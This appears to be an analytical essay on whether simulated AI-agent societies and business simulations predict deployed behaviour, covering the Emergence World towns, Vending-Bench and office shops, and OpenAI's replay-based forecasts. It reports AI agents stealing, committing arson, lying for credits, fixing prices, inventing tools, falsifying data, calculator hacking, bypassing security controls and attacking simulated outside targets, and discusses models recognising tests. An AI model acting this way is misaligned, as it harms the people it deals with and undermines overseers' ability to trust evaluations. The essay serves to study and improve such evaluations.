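The constitution's five original articles cover amendments, civic participation, contribution, changes of identity and the credit economy. The closest they come to a rule on honesty is requiring residents to support claims of progress with evidence. The printed version probably isn't missing any original articles, since Avaz reports that Claude's town ended with 37 and the paper says its residents added 32, which leaves five at the start.

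The paper also contradicts itself on this point, because its section on measurement defines deception as one of the acts that "break no explicitly prohibited rule". Press reports repeated the company's version that the rules forbade deception and hoarding, including Desmarais's (2026) *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds* for Euronews and Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds*. The published evidence doesn't show that the residents had read any rule against lying, though they may have seen other text that the paper doesn't print.

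This doesn't excuse the thefts and punches, because every turn's prompt stated that both were illegal, and the tool descriptions repeated the ban.

### What the shared prompt cannot explain

The prompt helps explain why there was any crime, but it can't by itself explain why Gemini's residents committed hundreds of crimes and Claude's none, because both groups received nearly the same text.

Flora's role description says that the economy should punish inaction. On the first day in Claude's town, Flora proposed an "Inaction Tax" to redistribute credits from stagnant residents, and six others voted for it. On the first day in Grok's town, Flora told Anchor that "tax evaders pay first" and stole Anchor's credits five minutes later. Flora had the same aim in both towns, but the method depended on the model, or on events that the model's earlier choices had set in motion.

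Anchor's role description calls complacency the enemy. After Blackbox punched Anchor in Grok's town, Anchor punched back and promised to "punch the complacency out". In Claude's town, Anchor proposed a law requiring public research claims to be testable.

The Claude residents also went against the prompt's instruction not to vote for everything. They cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% were in favour. The voting rule probably inflated this figure. A proposal passed automatically once six residents had joined its proposer, and proposals received 5.7 votes on average, so on many of them the remaining three residents may never have voted, and we can't tell whether they would have objected.

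These contrasts are good evidence that the four models respond differently to this prompt, but weaker evidence about the models in general, partly because the comparison was not quite even. Grok ran in a "non-reasoning" version, which answers without first working through the problem in writing. That setting may partly explain its quick retaliation, and a run with the reasoning version would help show how much.

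The models also differed in size, though Akkil and colleagues describe them as matched by cost. They chose "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" variants to save money, but Claude Sonnet is Anthropic's middle line, above the smaller Haiku. Some of the Claude town's stability could therefore come from greater ability, especially at planning how to stay alive.

The prompt differed between towns only in the model name that followed the words "Your brain is powered by". Language models are trained on text about Grok, Claude and their reputations, so a resident told that it is Grok may behave as people say Grok does. AI Governance Lead, a Substack newsletter, called the outcomes "remarkably on-brand" and took this as a sign of each model's personality, but models imitating their reputations would produce the same pattern. Swapping the names in the prompt would be an easy way to test which explanation is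 right.

All five towns used the same prompt layout. Turning a paragraph into a list can reverse how cooperative a model looks, so a different layout of the same prompt might have produced a different ranking.

### A town without crime and with 18 lies

Claude's town had no crimes but more confirmed deceptions than any other town. In a typical case, a resident told several others that it had no credits and would shut down unless somebody sent it one, while the town's ledger showed that the resident still had credits. The crime count didn't include these deceptions because it covered only the use of three tools, and residents could lie without using any of them.

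Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such false pleas. They set aside another 11 deceptive acts that were part of two declared experiments, in which residents spread false claims to see how the others would respond.

The figure of 18 overstates how widespread the lying was. All 29 acts came from about six episodes, because a plea sent to five residents counted five times. Claude's town had 18 confirmed deceptions in 15 days and Grok's had 4 in about four days, which is roughly one a day in each, so the totals don't show that Claude's residents were less honest. Still, the deceptions in Claude's town show that a crime count of zero is not enough to call a town well behaved.

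To find the lies, the researchers first had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge all 70,489 actions from the five towns. They then checked every accusation of deception against the credit ledger, the votes and the action log:

| Town | Confirmed | Wrong | Impossible to check | All accusations by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 18, plus 11 in declared experiments | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Gemini | 5 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
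| Grok | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 12 | 7 | 9 | 28 |

Outside Claude's town, the checks confirmed only 21 of the judge's 52 accusations. Some of the judge's mistakes penalised residents for telling the truth. When a Gemini resident complained that Anvil had stolen five credits and committed arson, the judge labelled this a fabrication, although the records showed that both claims were true. Such mistakes are more likely in violent towns, where residents have more real crimes to report, so using the judge's verdicts without checking them could make a violent town look dishonest as well.

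The judge over-counted crimes too. It found 23 violations in GPT-5-mini's town, none of them deceptions, but the log contains two successful crimes. The judge had counted failed attempts, and had counted a crime again when a resident wrote about it. Akkil and colleagues therefore took their crime figures from the log.

The judge could also miss lies, so the confirmed figures are minimum counts. It received at most 300 characters of detail for each action and only the surrounding batch of 50 actions, so lies by omission were hard to spot. It may also have been more lenient in Gemini's town, where the model came from the same family as the judge.

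Corruption looks much more common when measured by offers than by completed deals. Grok's residents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Across all five towns, the records contain only two confirmed vote trades, one of which the recipient rejected and refunded, and no completed bribes.

### Ten residents, fewer than two observations

The ten clean records in the Claude result are not independent observations, because the agents influence one another. In Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), Akkil says that an agent who receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crime spreads in the same way.

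The resulting loss of information can be calculated. Suppose that a measure such as crimes per resident has variance σ², and that any two residents of the same town have a correlation of ρ. This means that when one has a high count in some run, the other tends to have one too. The average over *n* residents then has a variance of

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*.

An average over *m* independent residents would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of observations:

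*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

With ten residents and a correlation of 0.5, this is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8. Larger towns hardly help:

| Correlation | 10 residents are worth | 1,000 residents are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The effective number of residents can't exceed 1/ρ, however many residents a town has. The 0.5 is only an illustration, because the real correlation in Emergence World is unknown. Estimating it would require several runs of the same town.

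Akkil and colleagues repeated each town several times but report one representative run of each. They say that the numbers varied between runs but the overall behaviour was consistent, which makes it unlikely that Claude's town was peaceful and Gemini's violent by luck. But readers can't tell how often Grok's town died out in its first week, or whether any Claude resident stole something in another run. If "several" meant three, and all three Claude towns were free of crime, the share of Claude towns with some crime could still be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level.

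### Four models in one town

The mixed town produced the study's most quoted claim, that Claude's residents turned to crime when they lived among other models. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift". They argue that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the population around it, so that testing a model alone can't establish that it is safe. They compared how often each model broke the rules in its own town and in the mixed one:

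| Model | Violations per 100 actions, own town | Violations per 100 actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude | 0 | 0.04 |

Claude's increase consists of three acts by one resident, Kade. By day 10, Flora, which ran on Gemini, had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade threatened Flora and then stole credits from it twice. The threat wouldn't count as a crime under the paper's definition, and the printed prompt doesn't clearly forbid it. Kade and Lovely, the two Claude residents, took 8,168 actions in all, and Lovely committed no violations.

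Kade may not have picked up a new norm. Nobody burned down its home in Claude's town, so we can't tell from that run how it would have reacted. The same model may be peaceful when left alone and retaliate when attacked, whoever its neighbours are. Adding one arsonist with a fixed script to a town of Claude residents would help distinguish between these explanations.

Deception by Claude residents didn't increase along with theft. None of the 12 confirmed deceptions in the mixed town came from them. This isn't evidence of improvement, because Claude's town had about six episodes among ten residents, and at that rate we would expect only about one from the mixed town's two Claude residents.

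The fall in Grok's rate is much larger. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a law-abiding majority restrained the Grok residents. But the mixed town had only three Grok residents, Genome, Anvil and Blackbox, whereas the rate for Grok's own town covers all ten roles. Anchor and Flora, who took part in the first fights and thefts in Grok's own town, ran on Gemini in the mixed town. A fairer comparison would use the same three roles in both towns. The Grok residents may also have had fewer neighbours who would hit back, which would have cut short the chains of retaliation seen in their own town.

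According to the paper, violations depended on the model, not the role, because Kade's violation rate was 0.07% when it ran on Claude and 3.6% when it ran on Grok. The model clearly mattered, but the three Gemini residents of the mixed town also differed from one another. Flora broke the rules in 7.8% of its actions, Mira in 3.1% and Anchor in 0.6%. Anchor had the lowest rate despite having the most openly aggressive role.

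Flora and Mira committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations. According to Avaz, they were a couple who went on an arson spree together. Most of the town's crime therefore came from one relationship, which might not form in another run.

The removal of the two main arsonists may also explain why crime in the mixed town levelled off, since there would be fewer fires without them even if the survivors' norms hadn't changed. Akkil and colleagues suggest instead that the behaviour reached saturation or that the residents developed some restraint. But seven of the ten residents had died by the end. According to the company's announcement, Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal, and Verdict adds that the same agent also voted to remove its partner.

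### Whether the towns needed 15 days

Akkil and colleagues compare ordinary agent tests to exams, which last minutes or hours, whereas companies will leave agents running for weeks or months. They expect small biases to build up over that time through an agent's memory and its interactions with others. Binksmith, whose AI Village is another long-running project, told Shaastra that agents' long-term behaviour needs study now that people hand them whole tasks.

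The towns support this case less than some coverage suggested. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* says the researchers believe the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. In Grok's town, however, the first punch came within hours, and five residents had broken the rules by the end of the first day. Akkil and colleagues also found that the towns had diverged within a week and that their eventual outcomes were essentially fixed by then. A one-week run would have shown most of the differences between the models, although longer runs were needed to establish this.

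The best evidence for using long runs comes from Claude's town, where all 29 of the judge's flags came after the ninth day. A one-week test would have found no crimes and no known lies. The delay doesn't show that time itself made the residents less honest. For example, the town had passed laws that rewarded attempts to falsify claims, which may have encouraged the deceptive experiments.

### Stated limits, outside reactions and reruns

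Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't rank models or establish causes, that it used the same ten residents and roles throughout, and that the companies' flagship models might behave differently. They also call their measures of crime and governance imperfect proxies.

The paper goes beyond these limits where it introduces the crime count. It says that a high count under identical rules shows that the tendency to coercion can be attributed to the model "rather than to environmental conditions". Comparing models under identical rules can show that they behave differently in the same environment, but not that the environment played no part. Every town had the arson tool and the line about social dominance, so there is no town without them for comparison.

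Verdict quotes Emergence's chief executive, Satya Nitta, as saying that no amount of "model-level guardrails" will keep such systems predictable over time. He recommends formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system can't take certain actions. The study didn't test formal verification or vary the strength of the models' guardrails. Claude's residents committed no crimes with only their training and the prompt's warnings to restrain them, which counts against the strongest version of his claim. His practical advice is still sensible, because software that blocks the arson command will prevent arson whatever the model outputs. According to Avaz, Nitta also stressed that the results are not a direct forecast of the real world.

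Outside reactions have come mostly from journalists and commentators. Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* objected that the experiment didn't seem to define a crime, but the paper does define one. AI Governance Lead praised the detailed logging but criticized the engineered tools and incentives, the small population, the role of chance and the lack of an independent audit. The engineered incentives are the most serious of these problems, and researchers can use the published prompts to test how much those incentives mattered.

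Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Emergence World with changed prompts. The nearest equivalent is a study of GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a limited resource and must avoid exhausting it. GovSim's developers found that agents did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Silverio et al., in *Reproducibility Study*, confirmed the improvement but traced most of it to the numerical instructions that came with the moral reasoning. Agents consistently did better with prompts that gave explicit numbers than with abstract ethical ones.

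A similar test of Emergence World could start by removing punching and intimidation from the list of ways to regain influence. Verdict reports that 507 of the Gemini town's 683 crimes were physical conflicts. If most of these disappeared after the edit, a single line of the prompt would account for much of the town's violence. If Gemini's residents kept punching one another without that incentive, there would be a much stronger case that the model itself is prone to violence in such a town.

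## Whether simulated choices predict behaviour in deployment

How useful a simulation is to a company depends on what the company wants to predict. Even if Gemini's residents still punched one another in an edited Emergence World, a company that wants Gemini to answer customers' emails wouldn't know how to interpret the result. Its agent can't physically attack anyone, and a model that is violent in a simulated town may or may not be rude to customers.

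### Four predictions

| Prediction | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A behaviour can occur | The agent could lie to a customer about a refund | One clear case, under conditions that could also arise in real use |
| One model does it more than another | Model A lies about refunds more than model B | Many runs of both models in the same varied situations |
| Something makes it more likely | A sales target increases the lying | Runs that differ only in the target, and ideally a trial in real use |
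| It will happen at a certain rate | The agent will lie in 3 of every 10,000 conversations | Situations sampled as often as they arise, and a later check against real use |

Simulations can predict how models rank more easily than how often each model will act ruthlessly in deployment, because an error that affects every model equally doesn't change the ranking. If a simulation makes every model act ruthlessly twice as often as it would in real use, the ranking is still correct but every rate is too high. The ranking can also be wrong if one model recognises the simulation and another doesn't.

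### From a simulated rate to a real one

The rate of a behaviour in deployment is a sum over all the situations that arise:

deployment rate = Σ P(*s*) × P(*b* | *s*)

P(*s*) is the share of sessions in which situation *s* arises, and P(*b* | *s*) is the chance that the model shows behaviour *b* in that situation. Most simulations estimate P(*b* | *s*) for one situation and provide no information about P(*s*).

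Suppose a model resorts to blackmail in 40% of runs of one scenario, and that this scenario arises once in 10 million sessions. In 100 million sessions it arises 10 times, so we should expect 10 × 0.4 = 4 attempts at blackmail. Applying the 40% rate to all 100 million sessions would wrongly predict 40 million attempts.

The estimate of four can be badly wrong in either direction:

| What is true in deployment | Calculation for 100 million sessions | Expected events |
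|---|---|---|
| The simulation was right | 10 × 40% | 4 |
| The model holds back when the situation is real | 10 × 4% | 0.4 |
| The situation is ten times as common as expected | 100 × 40% | 40 |
| A milder situation, which nobody tested, arises in 1 of 10,000 sessions | 10 × 40% + 10,000 × 1% | 104 |

The error in the last row is easy to make because researchers tend to write scenarios that produce the behaviour they are looking for. A dull situation that produces the behaviour 1% of the time can cause far more harm than a dramatic one that produces it 40% of the time, if the dull situation arises often enough.

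The same arithmetic can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a second model attempts blackmail in only 5% of runs of the dramatic scenario, but in 3% of the milder situations. In 100 million sessions it would make about 300 attempts, compared with 104 for the first model, even though the first model's rate in the dramatic scenario was eight times as high.

### A simulated shop and several real ones

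Vending machines are one of the few cases where a simulation can be compared with its real counterpart. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, built Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which the agent manages stock, prices, suppliers and daily fees for a simulated year. A model's score is its average over five runs. In a competitive version called the Arena, several agents sell in the same market.

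To see how simulated results would carry over to a real shop, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small one in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Customers repeatedly talked it into discounts. It once announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but resumed within days.

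PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* contrasts this with the simulation, where agents could outperform humans. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said the main reason for the difference was the customers. Other programs played the customers in the simulation, but real people could talk to the agent and "created all of these strange scenarios".

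A test of customer-service agents supports Petersson's explanation. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with real people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the retail tasks of τ-Bench, a widely used benchmark. The simulated users asked more questions and were more polite. According to the summary in *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), switching the model that played the user changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated users understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones, and an average over all the tasks could hide both errors.

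Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of the shop experiment, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, along with better tools and instructions. Loss-making weeks became rare, but so many things changed together that we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the newer models. The agents remained easy to fool. One employee persuaded them to agree to a contract fixing the January price of onions, which a 1958 US law forbids. Another convinced the shopkeeper agent that a colleague had been elected chief executive of the business. According to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, Wall Street Journal reporters got a similar machine to give away its entire stock.

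Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* covers seven real vending machines, six models and more than 500 customers. All the agents tried too hard to please. Claude Sonnet 4 sold one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. In nearly all cases of deception, the agent invented something to satisfy a customer. GPT-5, for example, described in detail a tool it supposedly had for filling Amazon shopping carts. It had no such tool, and didn't admit this even when an employee threatened to shut the system down.

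### Generous shopkeepers and ruthless ones

Newer models in the simulated business have had almost the opposite fault:

| Model | Conduct in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview | Formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a rival's prices |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Fixed prices, but less often, and did none of the rest |
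| Claude Fable 5 | Was the only one to start price-fixing in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and lied to a supplier about a cheaper offer |
| Claude Opus 5 | Made a record profit of $11,182 and broke 11 agreements with rivals |

The first two rows come from *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, the third from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* and the last from Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*. In other business simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

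The real shops used models from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, while the table covers later models, so the contrast doesn't show that simulation makes models ruthless or that real deployment makes them generous. A fair comparison would put the same model in both settings with the same instructions, and none of these accounts does that.

The two settings also gave the agents different opportunities. The simulated market had rivals with whom an agent could fix prices, while the accounts of the office shops mention no competitor that could have joined a cartel. In the formula, P(*s*) for price-fixing was therefore close to zero in the shops. Andon Labs reports that its real agents never sought more power than the business needed, but this is weak evidence of what they would have done if they had had a rival. Unlike the original simulation, the office shops had customers who begged for discounts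 every day.

Recognising the simulation may also have affected the models' choices. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Opus 4.6 indicated it knew the business was simulated, and Retail Systems reports the same of the models in the contest that Opus 5 won. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) warns that the result doesn't prove the model would act this way in a live business.

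According to Retail Systems, an Andon Labs co-founder concluded from the contest that even the most advanced models can't run real businesses without human supervision. The advice is sound, though the real shops support it for a different reason: customers easily fooled the agents. The contest shows that Opus 5 can cheat competitors and did so in a game, but not that it would cheat real ones. The model's suspicion that it was in a game doesn't guarantee that it would behave safely in deployment, because Claude models have attacked real systems that they mistook for simulated ones.

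### How real the real shops were

Parts of Project Vend were staged. In the first phase, the agent's email tool couldn't send real emails, and Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler. When Claude Sonnet 4 tried to email MIT about licensing algorithms from one of Andon's machines, a human reviewer stopped the message.

The customers were unusual too. Most worked at AI or technology companies, and Andon Labs reports that at nearly every machine they tried to trick the agent several times a day. Andon Labs accepted some loss of realism in return for free safety testing. The pressure also changed over time, and Anthropic believes its second-phase results improved partly because staff grew tired of asking for deals. An error rate from these offices would therefore be a poor prediction of the error rate at a railway station, even with the same model.

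Real shops reliably provide situations that nobody thought to simulate. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes how Andon Labs' café manager ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. A simulated café would lack a stove only if its programmer had thought of leaving one out. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026) describes how Andon Labs now turns the operating histories of its cafés and shops into repeatable tests. Unlike in most simulations, the situations in these tests come from real use, and only the model's response is simulated.

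### Forecasts that OpenAI checked against real use

OpenAI has taken this approach much further. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues extended the company's December 2025 work on "production evaluations", which are tests built from real conversations. They sampled users' conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations to measure how accurate the forecasts had been.

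Because the sample is random, situations appear in it about as often as in recent use, which gives an estimate of P(*s*). The new replies are used to estimate P(*b* | *s*). The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tested forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations. At least in ordinary chat, this removes one of the main reasons for doubting a simulated result, which is that the simulation looks like a test.

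The replays were good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Across nine kinds of forbidden content and three releases, 13 of the 27 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts correctly predicted 7. With smaller changes included, the replays were right in 20 of the 27 cases and the usual prompts in 16.

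Predicting the rates themselves was harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool did or returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
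| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast in the first row was impressively close, within 5% of the actual figure for false statements about tools. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given a third of that figure.

The worst failure, in the last row, was the forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was below the previous model's rate, and the true rate was 21 times the forecast.

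### How much the forecasts added

Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and observed rates, on a logarithmic scale, over the three releases. This figure overstates how accurate the forecasts are, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates are used as the prediction instead.

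The team preregistered the hypothesis that its forecasts would beat the simple assumption that rates would not change, and the results did not support it. The forecasts were more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but their average score was slightly worse. Where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts had a smaller error in 8 of 11 cases. Forecasts are most useful in these cases, although nobody knows beforehand which rates will change.

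A forecast can go wrong because users have started to ask for different things or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate these causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations, so that the situations matched exactly. The largest errors remained. They calculate that a perfectly reproduced environment would have reduced the worst error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. They suspect that the replays ran on different software from the product, and they have since fixed this. The result is discouraging for anyone building a simulated town, because a company with its own model and its users' actual messages still mispredicted one behaviour this badly, apparently because of a technical difference it hadn't considered important.

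The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind, but some were made after its release. The team registered its first set on 6 March 2026, improved the method after the model came out, and registered a new set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. It later corrected two errors, and both corrections made its own method look worse. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective. The team also found only in retrospect that an audit of the replays would have exposed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it, and by then the researchers knew there was something to find. *SimVerity* (2026), which tests whether an agent's success in simulation carries over to physical devices, similarly guards against hindsight by fixing six prediction rules before the physical trials.

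### Public conversations and agents at work

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests the same method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, wrote new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. For GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, the resulting rates were on average within a factor of about three of the real ones, which is surprisingly close for such old conversations.

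The method did much worse on the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to tool use, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, with errors about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. WildChat contains few such tasks, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user. Williams and colleagues found that the method correctly identified the worse of two models only 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

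Sheahan and Carroll then ranked models from four companies by how often a judge found anything wrong with their WildChat replies. They compared this ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios about serious misconduct. Among the 11 models in both rankings, 53 of 55 pairs were in the same order. One explanation is that everyday replies reflect a general tendency that also governs behaviour in dangerous situations. The other is that common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, largely determine both scores. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which is right. In either case, agreement between the two tests doesn't show that either predicts what the models do in deployment.

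Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because the agent may delete a file or call an outside service, and letting an unreleased model do this for real could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. A judge comparing real and simulated work picked the simulated version as real 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model could also consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only versions of online services, the rate rose to 49.5%, and the judge could no longer tell the two apart.

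OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to a current model. On 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as bypassing a security control, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. OpenAI presents this as a comparison between the models, not a forecast of how often Astra will misbehave.

That caution is justified, because Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out the tasks on which either model showed this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that suspicion explains the improvement, though a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Astra was also flagged more often than its predecessor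 for searching for passwords and other credentials, so the overall ranking doesn't hold for every kind of misbehaviour.

### Agents that meet other agents

All of these forecasts concern one model's next response to a user. They don't cover what happens when several agents respond to one another for days, and no published study appears to have predicted the rate of a group behaviour from a simulation and then checked it in real use. The evidence on real groups comes from field studies, such as those of the AI Village, which can show what happens but have no forecast to compare it with.

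In *Agents of Chaos*, as Kozobarich describes it, researchers tested tool-using agents with suspicious messages, requests from outsiders and coordination problems. In one scenario, two agents correctly rejected an attempt to manipulate them, but for a poor reason. Both relied on the same sign of identity, which an attacker might have controlled, and each took the other's agreement as independent confirmation. A count of successful attacks would have treated this as a successful defence, though the same agents might well fail against a slightly better attacker. Because the researchers chose the attacks, the study can reveal a weakness but can't show how often agents will meet someone who exploits it.

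Human steering is harder to identify on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026. Each agent's owner writes its instructions and can tell it what to post. If an agent calls for a revolt against humans, its model may have produced the idea from a bland prompt, or its owner may have asked for it as a joke. The posts are real behaviour in a public setting, but without the owners' prompts they are weaker evidence about the model than results from a simulation with published prompts. To estimate a propensity from the posts, researchers would first have to separate out those that owners requested.

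### Acts too rare to wait for

Sampling real conversations works badly for rare events. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. Even if a million replays contained no failures, the true rate could be as high as 3 in a million, or 300 cases in 100 million conversations.

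Testers often have to build the situation on purpose to observe such behaviour. In tests reported in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute gave the model a difficult security exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond its task and attacked simulated outside targets, for example by slipping malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. No responsible tester would run this experiment on real projects, and a developer can act on the result by writing clearer instructions, even without knowing how often the behaviour would occur in deployment.

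The institute doesn't know whether Astra attacked only because it correctly judged the targets to be simulated. If so, the attacks would be much weaker evidence of how Astra behaves in real use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a similar problem interpreting a low rate of misbehaviour. In its simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

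Critics of such experiments fairly object that deployed models may rarely have the opportunity to act as they did in the simulation. A blackmail scenario like Anthropic's needs an agent with access to email, a plan to replace it and a secret about the person in charge. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these conditions holds in one session in 1,000. If they are independent, all three coincide once in a billion sessions, and would probably never coincide in 100 million. If they always occur together, they would coincide in 100,000 of those 100 million sessions. The simulation can't show which is closer to the truth, because a 96% rate of blackmail is compatible with both.

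Developers can narrow this range by searching their logs for the conditions instead of the behaviour, since the conditions are more common and easier to recognise. Williams and colleagues suggest a related method, which is to sample dangerous situations more often than they occur naturally and then correct for this. If a situation is 1,000 times as common in the sample as in real use, each failure in that situation counts as a thousandth of a case. The correction works only for situations already in the logs, so it can't cover those that arise once a new model gains new tools.

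Past logs can also underestimate how often a situation will arise if people have a reason to create it. Few ordinary customers would ask a vending machine for $50,000 of credit, but the staff in those offices kept making such requests because they enjoyed it, and a thief would have a stronger motive. People who read about a contrived scenario that makes a model misbehave may also try it themselves, making the situation more common.

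## Designing and reporting a simulation that supports its claim

A well-designed simulation can show whether a sales agent's lying depends on the persona, the goal, the deadline or the layout of the prompt, but it can't show on its own how often the agent will lie to real customers. Many studies don't show even what the lying depends on. According to *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, researchers often present a few selected transcripts as evidence of realism and rarely measure how much their results vary between runs. The field is also growing fast. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 returned 4,200 results for that year alone.

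### TRAILS and the audit card

Ye and colleagues propose a checklist called TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations). It separates design changes, which alter the simulated system, from representation changes, which alter only how the prompt presents it.

| Kind of change | What the researcher can vary | Example in a simulated market |
|---|---|---|
| Design: agents | Model and settings, persona and goals, reasoning, memory | Let sellers remember past customers |
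| Design: interaction | Turns, visibility, available actions, interventions | Let buyers read one another's complaints |
| Design: whole system | Environment, institutions, number and mix of agents | Double the number of sellers |
| Representation | Layout, order of instructions, wording, display of past events, opening message | Write the persona as a list |

The researcher also has to decide whether each change is relevant to the claim. Ye and colleagues call a change relevant if, according to human studies or social theory, it has a meaningful counterpart in the phenomenon. By this test, moral framing is relevant to a claim about cooperation, but persona layout isn't. Both are representation changes, so the researcher can't tell from the table alone which changes are relevant.

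The Social Simulation Audit Card turns the checklist into five steps:

1. State the claim, its purpose and the property that has to survive the tests.
2. Classify each planned change as design or representation, and as relevant or irrelevant, with reasons.
3. Before seeing any results, register the alternatives, the parts that stay fixed, the models, the number of runs and the criterion for success.
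4. Report the size and uncertainty of each effect, and whether the claim met the criterion.
5. Give a verdict and limit the claim to the conditions tested.

A claim is *robust* if it meets the criterion under every change tested and the tests have enough coverage and precision. It is *scope-limited* if it holds under only some of the relevant conditions, and *implementation-sensitive* if an irrelevant choice substantially changes the conclusion. It is *inconclusive* if the tests are too few or too imprecise to tell. Finding no significant effect doesn't make a claim robust, because a small study can easily miss an effect.

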